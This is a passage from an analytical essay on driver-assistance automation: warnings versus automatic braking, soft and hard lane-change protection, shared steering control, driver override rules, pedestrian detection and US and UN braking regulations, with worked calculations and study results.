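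This experiment weakens the argument that a warning is safer because it keeps the driver involved. The students did all the emergency braking themselves, yet they still came to rely on the warnings to know when to brake. Automatic braking could help a driver who relies on warnings, but only if it can detect the danger that the warning system missed, and it may not if both systems depend on the same sensor.

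Itoh reports that the timing of a warning can affect this kind of reliance. He and Inagaki tested distracted drivers with two warning systems. One used a formula based on stopping distance, and the other warned each driver when that driver would normally brake. When the car ahead braked at 0.65 g, there were 10 rear-end collisions in 200 trials without a warning, none with the stopping-distance warning and 3 with the warning matched to the driver's usual braking.

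The stopping-distance warning had the best safety record while it worked, but drivers using it braked unnecessarily early. Itoh thought this might mean that they had begun to wait for the alarm instead of judging the danger for themselves. With the personal warning, drivers braked at about the same time as they did without a warning. Itoh preferred the personal warning for this reason, accepting somewhat less protection when the system worked in return for less danger if it failed.

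### Would drivers rely on emergency brakes?

Inagaki wrote in 2008 that there were no serious concerns about letting a machine act when a human was unable to, but Japanese regulators worried that drivers might stop watching the road if a car performed every safety action for them. Itoh reported the same year that Japan prohibited automatic emergency braking intended to avoid a collision. Manufacturers could use it only to reduce the damage from a crash, which Inagaki described as a deliberate downgrading of the technology. Some participants in the Advanced Safety Vehicle project wanted more precise research into overreliance, because drivers, especially older ones, might otherwise lose the benefit of a system that could act for them.

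Inagaki replied that drivers have much less reason to rely on emergency braking than on adaptive cruise control. Drivers use cruise control every day and can see that it works, so they may come to trust it in situations it cannot handle. Relying on it also lets them stretch their legs or think about their route. An emergency system rarely operates, so drivers have little experience on which to base their trust. When it does operate, it takes only a few seconds, which is too little time for them to do anything useful with the attention they save. Inagaki therefore doubted that drivers would turn their attention elsewhere and risk their lives on a system they might have no time to correct.

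This reply is weak because a driver can benefit from the system long before it brakes. If he believes that the car will stop itself, he can look at his phone for much of the journey or follow other cars more closely. Inagaki thought that a driver might not fully believe a car dealer who told him that the brakes would activate automatically, because he had had no chance to see them work. But Inagaki also accepted that people sometimes trust a system without concrete evidence that it deserves trust. Because the brakes rarely activate automatically, drivers may develop less trust from experience, but they also have few chances to discover that their trust is misplaced.

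Itoh, Fujiwara and Inagaki (2011), in *Driver Behavioral Changes through Interactions with an Automatic Brake System*, used a driving simulator to study how three systems affected drivers' behaviour: one that braked hard when a collision was imminent, one that began braking earlier and gently, and one that braked hard only to reduce the damage from an unavoidable crash. Drivers followed the car ahead more closely with all three. With the first system, they also waited until closer to a collision to brake when the car ahead slowed relatively gently. Itoh and colleagues concluded that none of the systems had led to dangerous changes such as overreliance.

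That conclusion supports Inagaki, but the shorter following distances are a small change in the direction the regulators feared. Drivers also followed more closely with the system that only reduced damage, so the Japanese restriction did not remove the effect. A short simulator experiment cannot show whether drivers adapt further over years of ordinary driving, when they may never see the brakes activate.

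The worked example helps show how much adaptation would matter. Of every 100 unsafe occasions on which the driver fails to brake, about 3 end in a crash with automatic braking and 22 with a warning. Leaving false activations aside, drivers with automatic braking would have to miss about seven and a half times as many hazards as drivers with warnings to crash as often. But if the computer detected only 80 per cent of unsafe situations, about 21 of the 100 occasions would end in a crash with automatic braking and 37 with a warning, and drivers with automatic braking would have to miss only about 76 per cent more hazards to crash as often. The regulators' concern is therefore much stronger for a system that often fails to detect danger than for one that rarely fails.

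## Blocking what the driver is doing, and letting the driver override

Automatic braking performs an action that the driver has left out. A car can also stop its driver from doing something, such as steering into the next lane when a faster car is approaching from behind. This is harder to justify, because a driver who is steering has chosen to act and may have a reason that the computer cannot detect. It is also harder to do well, because the computer has to infer what the driver is about to do before the car crosses the line, whereas in an emergency stop it only has to check whether the driver is pressing the brake pedal.

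The car can warn the driver, or it can apply soft or hard protection, as airliners do. Soft protection makes the steering wheel harder to turn, while hard protection locks the wheel, or ignores its movements and keeps the car in its lane.

### The lane-change model

The second half of Inagaki and Sheridan's probability model compares these three responses. The computer first judges whether the driver is about to change lanes and then whether the change is safe, the reverse of the order in the braking model. A now means that the driver is about to change lanes, and NA that he is not. U means that another vehicle makes the change unsafe, and S that the change is safe. Quotation marks again show what the computer judges to be true.

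Suppose the driver is about to make an unsafe lane change. Hard protection prevents the crash if the computer gets both judgements right:

P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

A warning or soft protection works only if the driver also breaks off the manoeuvre, which the model writes as BO:

P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)

P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)

Hard protection therefore prevents at least as many of these crashes as soft protection or a warning. The formulas do not show which of those two prevents more, because that depends on whether drivers give up more readily when they feel the wheel stiffen or when they hear an alert.

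If the lane change is safe, the computer may still oppose it. The probability of this error is the same for all three responses:

P("A"|A) × P("U"|S)

The consequences differ, however. A false warning is annoying, and false soft protection requires some effort from the driver, but false hard protection prevents the driver from changing lanes. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that designers can easily make this error rare. Engineers tend to accept false alarms to miss fewer dangers, and drivers with different skills disagree about how large a gap is safe, so no single threshold will suit them all.

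The computer can also respond when the driver does not intend to change lanes. If another vehicle is approaching, the probability of this error is P("A"|NA) × P("U"|U), so the computer only has to misread the driver. If the lane is clear, it has to misjudge the traffic as well, so the error is much less likely. An unnecessary warning irritates the driver, but he may never notice unnecessary protection, because he feels it only if he tries to steer out of the lane. This advantage disappears if the car sounds an alert whenever the protection activates. Waiting longer would help the computer read the driver's intention but, as with braking, would make a warning less useful.

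An example with invented numbers shows how the benefits and drawbacks compare. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 lane changes are unsafe and would end in a crash. The computer detects 90 per cent of intended lane changes and 98 per cent of unsafe situations, and it misjudges 1 per cent of safe situations as unsafe. A warning makes 80 per cent of drivers give up an unsafe change they are about to make, and stiffening the wheel makes 85 per cent give it up.

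| Result per 10,000 lane changes | Warning | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 7.1 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| Safe lane changes opposed | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Effect on a driver making a safe change | Hears a false alert | Has to use more force | Cannot change lanes |

Hard protection prevents about 1.3 more crashes than soft protection, but it also blocks 90 safe lane changes. Most of the blocked drivers would lose only a little time. But if more than about one in 68 of them had to change lanes to avoid an equally bad crash, soft protection would be better, provided that those drivers pushed through the resistance in time.

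### Blind-spot experiments

Experiments are needed to find out how many drivers give up an unsafe lane change. In the 2006 simulator test described earlier, Inagaki and Itoh found that a warning and cancelled steering both reduced blind-spot collisions significantly (p = 0.002 and p = 0.004). There were two more collisions with cancelled steering than with the warning, a difference too small to contradict the model's prediction that hard protection does at least as well as a warning.

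In the 2008 experiment by Inagaki and colleagues, the automatic action was a form of soft protection, and drivers who were uncertain could weaken it by reasoning wrongly. For example, a driver who feels the wheel stiffen but sees nothing in his mirror might conclude that the system has made a mistake and steer against the resistance.

*Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) tested all three responses in a simulator with a vehicle hidden in the blind spot. Hard protection prevented more collisions than soft protection, which did about as well as the warning. In the model's terms, drivers were about as likely to break off when the wheel resisted them as when they heard an alert. If this holds generally, any reason to prefer soft protection to a warning must be something other than preventing more crashes.

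A later experiment showed a clearer advantage for systems that resisted or cancelled the driver's steering. In *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Muslim and Itoh divided 40 drivers into four groups of ten, and each driver met four hazards while changing lanes. Drivers without support collided in 27 of 40 encounters. Those with soft protection, which stiffened the wheel, collided in 10, and those with hard protection, which took over the steering, collided in none. The fourth group had an adaptive system and collided in 5. This system stiffened the wheel if the driver could have seen the other vehicle through a window or mirror, and took over the steering only if the vehicle was in the blind spot. Drivers trusted the adaptive system significantly more than hard protection.

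The adaptive system was therefore somewhat less safe, but drivers trusted it more and had more control. But the test favoured hard protection, because the systems could detect all four hazards. The simulator also made drivers more dependent on help than they would be on a road. Muslim and Itoh (2021) explain in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* that drivers could not see into the simulated blind spot even if they turned their heads.

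Training may make up for some of the lost safety. In another experiment, Muslim and Itoh had 42 drivers face the same four kinds of hazard on each of four days over a month. On the first day, without support, the drivers collided in 77 of 168 encounters. With the adaptive system, they collided in 26 on the second day, after reading its manual, then in 8 on the third and none on the fourth, after practical training. The experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so some of this improvement may have come from meeting the same hazards repeatedly. Few private drivers would receive four sessions of training for one safety system.

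### When the blocked manoeuvre is the only escape

The most serious objection to hard protection comes from Inagaki himself, in the Japanese essay *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?", 2018). In his example, a driver is following a petrol tanker when it brakes so suddenly that he will hit it even if he brakes as hard as he can. He steers right to escape, with no time to check the lane. Another car is approaching in that lane, so the hard protection keeps his car going straight. Astonished, he turns the wheel further, and may hit the tanker before he understands what is happening.

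This would count as a success in the lane-change model, because the other lane was unsafe and the system prevented the change. The model has no category for a lane change that is dangerous but less dangerous than staying in the current lane. Designers could programme the protection to release the steering if the vehicle ahead brakes sharply, but the computer would then have to compare two possible collisions within a fraction of a second. Such a release would also help only with the escapes the designers had thought of.

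Inagaki argues that the computer cannot reliably tell a mistaken lane change from a sound one. One driver may not have noticed the approaching car. Another may have seen it and judged it far enough away. A third may know that the lane is dangerous but have to avoid an obstacle in front of him. All three turn the wheel in the same direction. Inagaki therefore considers soft protection, which resists the driver's steering but can be overridden, the safer choice for lane changes, because the third driver can still get past the obstacle. He accepts that there will be crashes when the first driver also pushes through the resistance.

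*Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (Alzamili, 2020) tested a situation much like this one. It is the doctoral thesis of the same Husam Muslim who worked with Itoh. Half of its 48 drivers had soft protection, which raised the torque needed to turn the wheel from 1 newton-metre to as much as 9.6. The other half had hard protection, which disconnected the steering wheel and kept the car in its lane. Each driver met two hazards that the systems could handle and two that exceeded their limits.

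Two hazards were beyond the systems' limits. In one, a driver pulled out to overtake a slow car, and the system intervened because a motorbike was in his blind spot. The slow car then stopped suddenly, and braking alone could almost never prevent a collision. In the other, a fast car approached from behind, and the systems could not detect it.

| Hazards | Collision with | Soft protection | Hard protection |
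|---|---|---|---|
| Within the system's limits | A vehicle in the next lane | 6 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Within the system's limits | The car ahead | 1 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Beyond the system's limits | A vehicle in the next lane | 23 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Beyond the system's limits | The car ahead | 9 of 48 | 20 of 48 |

Hard protection prevented every sideways collision it was designed to prevent. In situations beyond its limits, drivers with hard protection ran into the car ahead more than twice as often as those with soft protection. These figures combine both hazards, so they do not show how many collisions happened when the slow car stopped. They support Inagaki's concern that drivers may need to recover the steering at once when something unexpected happens ahead.

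The experiment produced 39 collisions with soft protection and 43 with hard protection, but half of the hazards were beyond the systems' limits, probably a far larger share than on a real road. Soft protection led to 4 more collisions than hard protection within the limits and 8 fewer beyond them. At these rates, and if all collisions count equally, hard protection would be better overall only if drivers met hazards within the limits more than twice as often as hazards beyond them. The counts are small, so this is only a rough guide, but the choice depends on what share of the hazards on the road the designers have foreseen.

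Drivers with hard protection also took longer to brake than drivers with soft protection, although they still controlled the speed. This was true whether the hazard was within the limits or beyond them. Alzamili suggests that the drivers with hard protection were distracted when the car stopped following the steering wheel.

### Why drivers' acceptance differs

Experiments have given mixed results on whether drivers accept hard protection. In a 2006 experiment, students found cancelled steering significantly less acceptable than a warning, but Itoh and Inagaki later found hard protection as acceptable as a warning or soft protection. In Alzamili's experiment, drivers accepted hard protection more than soft protection when the hazards were within the system's limits, and less when the hazards exceeded those limits.

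Surprise may explain part of this, since it also affected acceptance in the 2007 experiment by Inagaki and colleagues. After the 2006 test, Inagaki and Itoh proposed making automatic steering more acceptable through either soft protection or an announcement as the machine acts (level 6.5 on the scale of automation). Alzamili's hard protection sounded one tone just before it took over, another when the danger in the next lane had passed, and a third when it returned the steering. These tones may be why drivers preferred it when it worked, although the experiments also differed in their participants and traffic scenarios.

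Alzamili's results also suggest that drivers' acceptance of the system depends on whether they have experienced it failing. A high rating from drivers who have met only hazards the system can handle is weak evidence of how they will feel once it has prevented them from steering around a stopped car. Soft protection lets the driver take back authority, a compromise that Inagaki and Sheridan also suggest for braking, but it means that drivers can override the system even when they are mistaken.

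### Sharing the steering wheel

Soft protection is a brief form of shared control, which some lane-keeping systems use continuously. In haptic shared control, the driver feels the machine's guidance as a force on the steering wheel. In a 2022 debate by de Winter and colleagues, Abbink defended shared control and de Winter defended traded control, in which the driver or the machine steers, but not both at once. Petermeijer looked for common ground.

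Abbink's main argument is that traded control turns drivers into supervisors, and people supervise poorly. They stop noticing what is happening, lose practice and trust the machine too much or too little. Like Inagaki, he thinks private drivers are less able to cope with this than airline pilots. Drivers who share control have to keep steering, and can feel through the wheel how the automation is steering. If they disagree, they can correct it without switching it off. Abbink cites a simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues in which a sensor failed just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed on the road, but those who had been supervising automatic steering drove off it.

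De Winter replies that such failures are rare and that shared control does little for ordinary driving. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road were on average 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane with shared control and 8.7 centimetres without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113.3 kilometres per hour compared with 105.7, which could cancel out the benefit. He also points out that the driver and the machine will sometimes push against each other, for example when the driver steers to overtake and the machine steers to stay in the lane. Software that predicts the driver's intentions can reduce these conflicts, but its predictions will sometimes be wrong.

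De Winter's most direct evidence against letting drivers override comes from an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues on emergency steering. He uses their results to estimate what would happen if the automation steered correctly in 99 per cent of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1 per cent. In 1,000 emergencies, there would be 10 collisions if the driver could not interfere, 55 if the driver shared control with strong guiding forces, and 228 if those forces were weak. He argues that even if the automation were right only 75 per cent of the time, drivers who shared control would crash more often than those who could not interfere.

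These estimates support hard protection in emergencies where the automation can determine which way to steer. They are less informative about the tanker case, where the computer has correctly detected a car in the next lane and applies a rule that is usually right, but has no information about why the driver is steering. How often such cases occur matters as much as how reliable the sensors are.

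Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the comparison. He accepts automatic emergency braking because it acts only at the last moment, when a human could no longer respond. De Winter objects that this excludes the best example of traded control from a debate about it. Both accept that a machine may brake by itself, so they disagree only about who should steer during the rest of the journey while automation remains imperfect.

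Petermeijer thinks both chose evidence that suited them. Imperfect automation will annoy drivers under either arrangement, and a driver with his hands on the wheel may still not be paying attention. In a test-track study he worked on, the automation steered too close to a parked car. Drivers preferred shared control, in which they had to push against the automation, to traded control, in which it switched off when they took over.

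Petermeijer's proposed common ground is that traded control suits simple surroundings, where the machine is reliable and can warn the driver well in advance or bring the car to safety itself. Shared control suits more complex surroundings, where the limits of the automation are unclear and the driver may have to correct it at once. In dense city traffic, the driver may have to steer alone. He presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing on real roads. Emergency braking fits the hypothesis well, because a computer can establish fairly easily that a crash is about to happen and that braking hard is the right response. Blocking a lane change fits less well, because the right response also depends on what is in front of the car and what the driver has seen.

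### Rules on overriding

Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project mostly sided with the driver. Its principle that the driver should be able to override a system allows soft protection against a lane change but not hard protection. Inagaki lists other guidelines that the project drew up between 1996 and 2000: a system should support safe and steady driving, hand control back smoothly when a situation goes beyond its range, and not make the driver overconfident. The driver should monitor the system while it is working. In 2009 the project set up a task force to reconsider how drivers and systems should divide authority and responsibility. Japan has since become more willing to let cars act, and began requiring automatic emergency braking on new models in 2021.

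European law also lets drivers override speed assistance. Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the European Union have needed intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and responds when the driver exceeds it. Manufacturers can use a warning, a vibrating or resisting accelerator pedal, or an automatic reduction in power. In each case, the driver can still go faster by pressing the pedal normally. The driver can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

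In the Delft debate, de Winter suggested a stricter version that would make speeding impossible, whereas the European system still allows deliberate speeding. But the stricter version would also enforce the computer's mistakes. If a car on a motorway misread a sign on a side road and slowed to 30 kilometres per hour, its driver could not override it.

The United Nations regulation on acceleration control for pedal error, which entered into force in 2025, gives the car more authority. It covers drivers who press the accelerator when they mean to brake. If the driver presses the accelerator hard with an obstacle close in front, the car must limit its acceleration. Japan plans to require the technology on new cars from 2028.

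Inagaki explains why hard protection is easier to defend here than in a lane change. In psychology, a mistake is carrying out the wrong intention, and a slip is having the right intention but doing something else. A driver who changes lanes without seeing the car behind is making a mistake, which from outside looks the same as a sound decision. A driver who stamps on the accelerator while facing a wall in a car park has almost certainly slipped. If the car blocks the pedal, it overrides what he is doing but does what he wants. The Japanese guidelines on following the driver's intent and letting him override the system therefore conflict here, and following his intent is safer for him.

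The inference is strong only in narrow circumstances. A driver trapped on a railway crossing may have to accelerate through the lowered barrier, and a car that treated the barrier as an obstacle would keep him on the tracks. Designers could allow for this by releasing the block if he lifts his foot and deliberately presses the accelerator again, although a panicking driver may do the same.

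## Pedestrian safety when a driver is aboard

A pilot who wrongly overrides a safety system is likely to suffer the consequences along with everyone else on board, but a driver who does so near a pedestrian may not be hurt at all. The human-centred rule gives the driver final authority over the car, while the pedestrian bears most of the physical risk without having agreed to it. Inagaki's idea that operators could approve automatic life-saving actions in advance does not help here, because the driver would give that approval, not the pedestrian. In practice, regulators decide on pedestrians' behalf which systems a car must have and whether its driver may switch them off.

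The driver must be able to brake for a pedestrian the car has missed, and nobody proposes to prevent this. The driver and the car conflict only when the car brakes for a pedestrian and the driver wants to keep going. A designer could resolve this by having the car brake whenever either of them decides that it should. Suppose the driver fails to brake for 5 per cent of pedestrians in danger, and the system for 20 per cent. If these failures are independent, both fail for only 1 per cent. Darkness makes pedestrians harder for both to detect, so the real figure would be higher. The car would also brake unnecessarily whenever either of them wrongly decided that it should brake.

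### How much the reaction time matters

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. On a dry road the car can slow at about 8 metres per second squared. Once braking begins, it needs this distance to stop:

speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 13.9² ÷ 16 = 12.1 metres

A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 20.8 metres before braking. Only 4.2 metres remain, so the car hits the pedestrian at about 40 kilometres per hour. An automatic system that reacts in 0.3 seconds stops the car after 16.2 metres, with nearly 9 metres to spare. It could take 0.6 seconds longer to confirm the pedestrian was real and still stop in time.

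This margin disappears quickly in worse conditions. The table gives the speed at impact, assuming the car can slow at only 4 metres per second squared on a wet road.

| Situation at 50 km/h | Driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds | System that reacts in 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 25 metres ahead, dry road | 40 km/h | No collision |
| Pedestrian 25 metres ahead, wet road | 45 km/h | 18 km/h |
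| Pedestrian detected only at 15 metres, dry road | 50 km/h | 16 km/h |
| Pedestrian steps out at 10 metres, dry road | 50 km/h | 36 km/h |

When the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the driver hits him before touching the brakes. The automatic system also hits him, but at a lower speed, which reduces the risk of severe injury. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated from American crashes that a pedestrian's average risk of severe injury is about 50 per cent at an impact speed of 50 kilometres per hour and 25 per cent at 37.

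In such cases, the driver's choice of speed matters more than anything he does after the pedestrian appears. On a dry road, a car with the automatic system can stop within 10 metres from up to 38 kilometres per hour, while a driver who brakes for himself can do so from no more than 20. If a driver relied on the system and passed a row of parked cars at 50, pedestrians would lose much of the protection it gives them. Automatic braking therefore works best alongside limits on speed, although the speed assistance that European cars must have still lets the driver exceed the limit.

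### Braking before the pedestrian is in the way

The calculation treats the pedestrian as an obstacle that is either there or not, but the system often has to decide before he is in front of the car. At 50 kilometres per hour, it must detect the danger when the car is 16.2 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, from the point where their paths cross. A person walking at 5 kilometres per hour covers 1.6 metres in that time, so a pedestrian heading for the middle of a car 1.8 metres wide is still about 0.7 metres outside its path when the system has to react.

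Another person in the same place, walking at the same speed, may be about to stop at the kerb. If the system waits until the pedestrian enters the car's path, it will brake less often for people who would have stopped, but the car will be travelling at about 39 kilometres per hour when it hits someone who does not stop. Better sensors cannot remove this difficulty, because the system has to predict what a person will do. Driving more slowly reduces it, because at 30 kilometres per hour the walking pedestrian is only about 0.2 metres outside the car's path when the system has to react.

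City drivers pass many people who are close to the road but in no danger, so even a small error rate can matter. If a car passes 100 such people a day and misjudges one in 10,000, it will brake unnecessarily about once every 100 days. At one in 100,000, it will do so about once every three years.

A missed detection endangers the pedestrian, while false braking endangers the occupants of the car behind or a motorcyclist following too closely. Seat belts and bodywork protect people in cars, so a low-speed rear-end collision is usually less serious than hitting a pedestrian at the same speed. This justifies accepting more than one false braking for each pedestrian saved, but not an unlimited number. The earlier comparison of warnings and automatic braking also applies here, with the pedestrian's injuries counted as part of the harm from a crash.

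Drivers have reported false braking on real roads. In 2024 the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), upgraded an investigation into unexpected braking covering nearly three million Hondas. *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, in the trucking magazine Land Line, describes another investigation, which began in 2023 after 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks. Some of the trucks had come to a complete stop in a traffic lane with nothing in front of them. Truckers also blamed false braking on the shadows of overpasses and on guardrails in curves. Complaints are not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many kilometres the complainants drove without trouble. Heavy trucks also behave differently from cars.

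### When the driver brakes and the car steers

A driver who cannot stop in time may still be able to steer around the pedestrian. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, but the distance needed to steer around someone rises only in proportion to speed. At any speed, a car that can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared needs about 0.77 seconds, the square root of (2 × 1.5 ÷ 5), to move 1.5 metres sideways.

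| Speed on a dry road | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to steer clear |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 metres | 6.5 metres |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 metres | 10.8 metres |
| 80 km/h | 30.9 metres | 17.2 metres |

On a wet road with half the grip of a dry one, a car at 50 kilometres per hour would need about 24 metres to stop but only 15 to steer clear. These distances leave out reaction time and the time the car takes to respond to the steering wheel, but they explain why engineers are interested in evasive steering. Braking is better at low speeds, but at higher speeds steering can avoid collisions that braking cannot.

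Inagaki's group studied how far a machine could help a driver avoid pedestrians without taking the decision from the driver. In *Evaluation of a Driving Support System for Collision Avoidance with Autonomous Steering*, Horikome, Inagaki and Itoh (2009) used a driving simulator to compare two kinds of support for a driver approaching a crossing pedestrian. Both warned the driver as the car came closer. One then increased the braking force when the driver pressed the brake, while the other steered the car automatically, starting a manoeuvre the driver had not begun.

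Four years later the same researchers proposed a compromise. *Effectiveness and Driver Acceptance of a Semi-Autonomous Forward Obstacle Collision Avoidance System* (Itoh, Horikome and Inagaki, 2013) describes a system that lets the driver decide whether to avoid a pedestrian or an object on the road. If he brakes without steering, the system treats this as a sign that he wants to avoid the obstacle and turns the steering wheel itself. The researchers considered this semi-autonomous system compatible with human-centred automation because the car does not begin an evasive manoeuvre until the driver has shown that he wants one.

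They tested it in a medium-fidelity driving simulator and found that it improved safety in emergencies and that drivers accepted the automatic steering. This agrees with the earlier finding that people more readily accept a machine that helps them do what they want than one that stops them. However, a driver in a simulator has little reason to worry about whom else the car might hit, and this matters more for steering than for braking.

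In the example with a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, how much the system could help depends on how soon the driver brakes. A driver who brakes after one second still has 11.1 metres left. With braking alone, he would hit the pedestrian at about 14 kilometres per hour, 1.25 seconds after he starts to brake. In that time, a sideways acceleration of only about 2 metres per second squared could move the car 1.5 metres, enough to miss the pedestrian. A driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds reaches the pedestrian only a third of a second after he starts to brake. Even at 5 metres per second squared, the car would move less than 30 centimetres sideways, which is too little to help much.

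The system steers only if the driver brakes, so it gives no help to a driver who is looking at his phone or has lost consciousness, although a pedestrian in front of such a driver is in the greatest danger. Designers could add automatic braking for this case, but the machine would be making the decision that was reserved for the driver under the compromise. They could also let the system act sooner by accepting an earlier sign of intention, such as lifting the foot from the accelerator, but drivers do this for many reasons unrelated to pedestrians.

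Pressing the brake also may not amount to a decision to steer. The driver has shown that he wants to avoid the pedestrian, but not that he wants to steer to do so. He may have braked in a straight line because he had just seen a cyclist beside him. If the car then steered, it would follow his aim but overrule his choice of means. The compromise fully respects the driver's authority only if he would have agreed to the manoeuvre given time to consider it.

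### Whom the car steers towards

Steering to avoid a pedestrian can bring the car into the path of another, which braking in a straight line cannot do. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.85 metres free on each side. If it moves 1.5 metres sideways, it crosses the lane boundary by about 0.65 metres, into space that an oncoming car, a cyclist or someone waiting at the kerb may be using.

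The system must therefore detect whether that space is empty as well as whether the pedestrian is real. If it misses a cyclist next to the car, steering endangers someone who was previously safe, whereas missing the pedestrian only leaves him in the danger he was already in. A cautious designer would allow automatic steering only when the sensors showed that the space was clear, and have the car brake in its lane otherwise. The car would then avoid fewer collisions, especially on busy streets, where pedestrians and cyclists are most common.

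The pedestrian's reaction is also uncertain. During the 0.77-second manoeuvre, a person walking at 5 kilometres per hour moves about 1.1 metres. Steering behind him therefore works well if he keeps walking, but badly if he sees the car and jumps back. Braking helps whichever way he moves, because it gives him more time and reduces the speed of any impact.

Evasive steering can also endanger the car's occupants. Steering around a pedestrian and into a tree could kill the driver, and few people would buy a car they expected to do this. But the occupants, unlike the pedestrian, chose to travel in a machine that endangers others. In its 2017 guidelines, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving ruled out offsetting victims against one another, but it also held that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them.

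Taken literally, that principle forbids steering towards a bystander to protect the occupants. It gives less guidance when the choice is between two pedestrians, or between a small risk to the occupants and a large one to someone on the road. Hard braking is a common example of the second choice. It can throw the occupants against their seat belts and expose them to a rear-end collision, but these risks are small compared with the danger to a pedestrian hit at 40 kilometres per hour. The case for letting the machine act without the driver's consent is therefore much stronger for braking than for steering.

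### Evidence from real crashes

In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, compared cars with and without braking systems that detect pedestrians. She studied nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes involving cars of model years 2017 to 2020. Cars with the system had a 27 per cent lower rate of pedestrian crashes and a 30 per cent lower rate of crashes that injured a pedestrian.

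The benefit depended on light. The system reduced the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32 per cent in daylight and 33 per cent in poor light with street lamps. On dark roads without lighting, Cicchino found no difference between cars with and without the system. She also found no benefit on roads with speed limits of 50 miles per hour (80 kilometres per hour) or more, or when the car was turning. Higher speed makes detection harder, since a system that reacts in 0.3 seconds has to detect a pedestrian nearly 38 metres away to stop from 80 kilometres per hour.

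These limits matter because NHTSA's analysis for its braking rule found that more than three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happened in poor light. A 27 per cent fall in all pedestrian crashes may therefore overstate the fall in deaths. The comparison is also observational, so differences in who drove the two groups of cars, or where they drove them, could explain part of the result.

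A larger American study, published in 2025, found that pedestrian braking reduced frontal crashes with people outside a motor vehicle by only 9 per cent. The study covered model years 2015 to 2023 and came from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. Its figure is not directly comparable with Cicchino's because it includes crashes with cyclists, whom many of the earlier systems could not detect. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that every car with pedestrian braking will achieve her 27 per cent reduction.

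Tests in darkness help to explain why the results vary. In 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported tests in which its staff drove three cars at night towards a dummy crossing the road, at 25 miles per hour (40 kilometres per hour). A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 88 per cent of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 84 per cent, while a Subaru Forester hit it only once. The dummy's clothing varied, and reflective strips like those road workers wear made it harder for the Honda and the Mazda to detect, although they help human drivers to see people.

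Drivers might therefore easily see a road worker their car has missed, which supports keeping them responsible for watching the road and able to brake. The results do not support letting drivers cancel the car's braking, because failing to detect someone is a different error from braking when nobody is there. The Subaru's performance also suggests that designers can improve detection in the dark considerably.

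### What the rules require

Two sets of rules govern much of this technology. UN Regulation 152 (R152) applies to passenger cars and light vans in the many countries that use the United Nations system of vehicle approval. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) is the American standard that carmakers will have to meet. The eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, publishes its text as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

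| Subject | R152 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which the car must brake for pedestrians | At least 20 to 60 km/h | Between 10 and 73 km/h |
| Result required in pedestrian tests | No collision at lower speeds, a slower impact at higher ones | No contact with the dummy |
| Light in pedestrian tests | Daylight | Daylight and darkness |
| False activation | Designers must minimise it and show how the car responds in set scenarios | In set tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g |
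| Interrupting the braking | The driver must be able to do so | No requirement |
| Switching the system off | Allowed, with safeguards | Forbidden, with a few exceptions |

R152 does not make the system compulsory, but lets countries do so. The European Union has required pedestrian braking on all new cars since July 2026. *Australian Design Rule 98/02*, a consultation draft from Australia's infrastructure department that adapts the UN text, would apply the pedestrian and bicycle requirements to all the vehicles it covers, not only to those whose makers seek approval for them.

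FMVSS 127 is stricter about pedestrians, especially in darkness. Its dark tests allow no more than 0.2 lux of surrounding light, far less than an ordinary street lamp provides, and testers run them with headlamps on low beam and again on high beam. These tests address the main weakness in Cicchino's results. However, they take place on a dry track with clean sensors and no rain or fog. In the earlier example, a car that stopped with almost 9 metres to spare on a dry road hit the pedestrian at 18 kilometres per hour on a wet one, so passing the test does not guarantee that a car will avoid a pedestrian in bad weather.

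The UN rule may also become stricter for night driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025), Germany asked the responsible UN working party in September 2025 to work on pedestrian braking at night. Several delegations responded positively, but the request was only a proposal for future work.

Both rules try to limit false braking. Under R152, false warnings and false braking should not be so common that they encourage drivers to switch the system off. A 2021 supplement, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020), revised the assessment of false reactions. In the American tests, a car must not brake at more than 0.25 g for harmless objects such as a steel plate on the road. That limit is about 2.5 metres per second squared, less than a third of the braking in the stopping example. A few such tests cannot cover everything that might trigger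 false braking, but they set a minimum that regulators can check.

### Switching off and overriding

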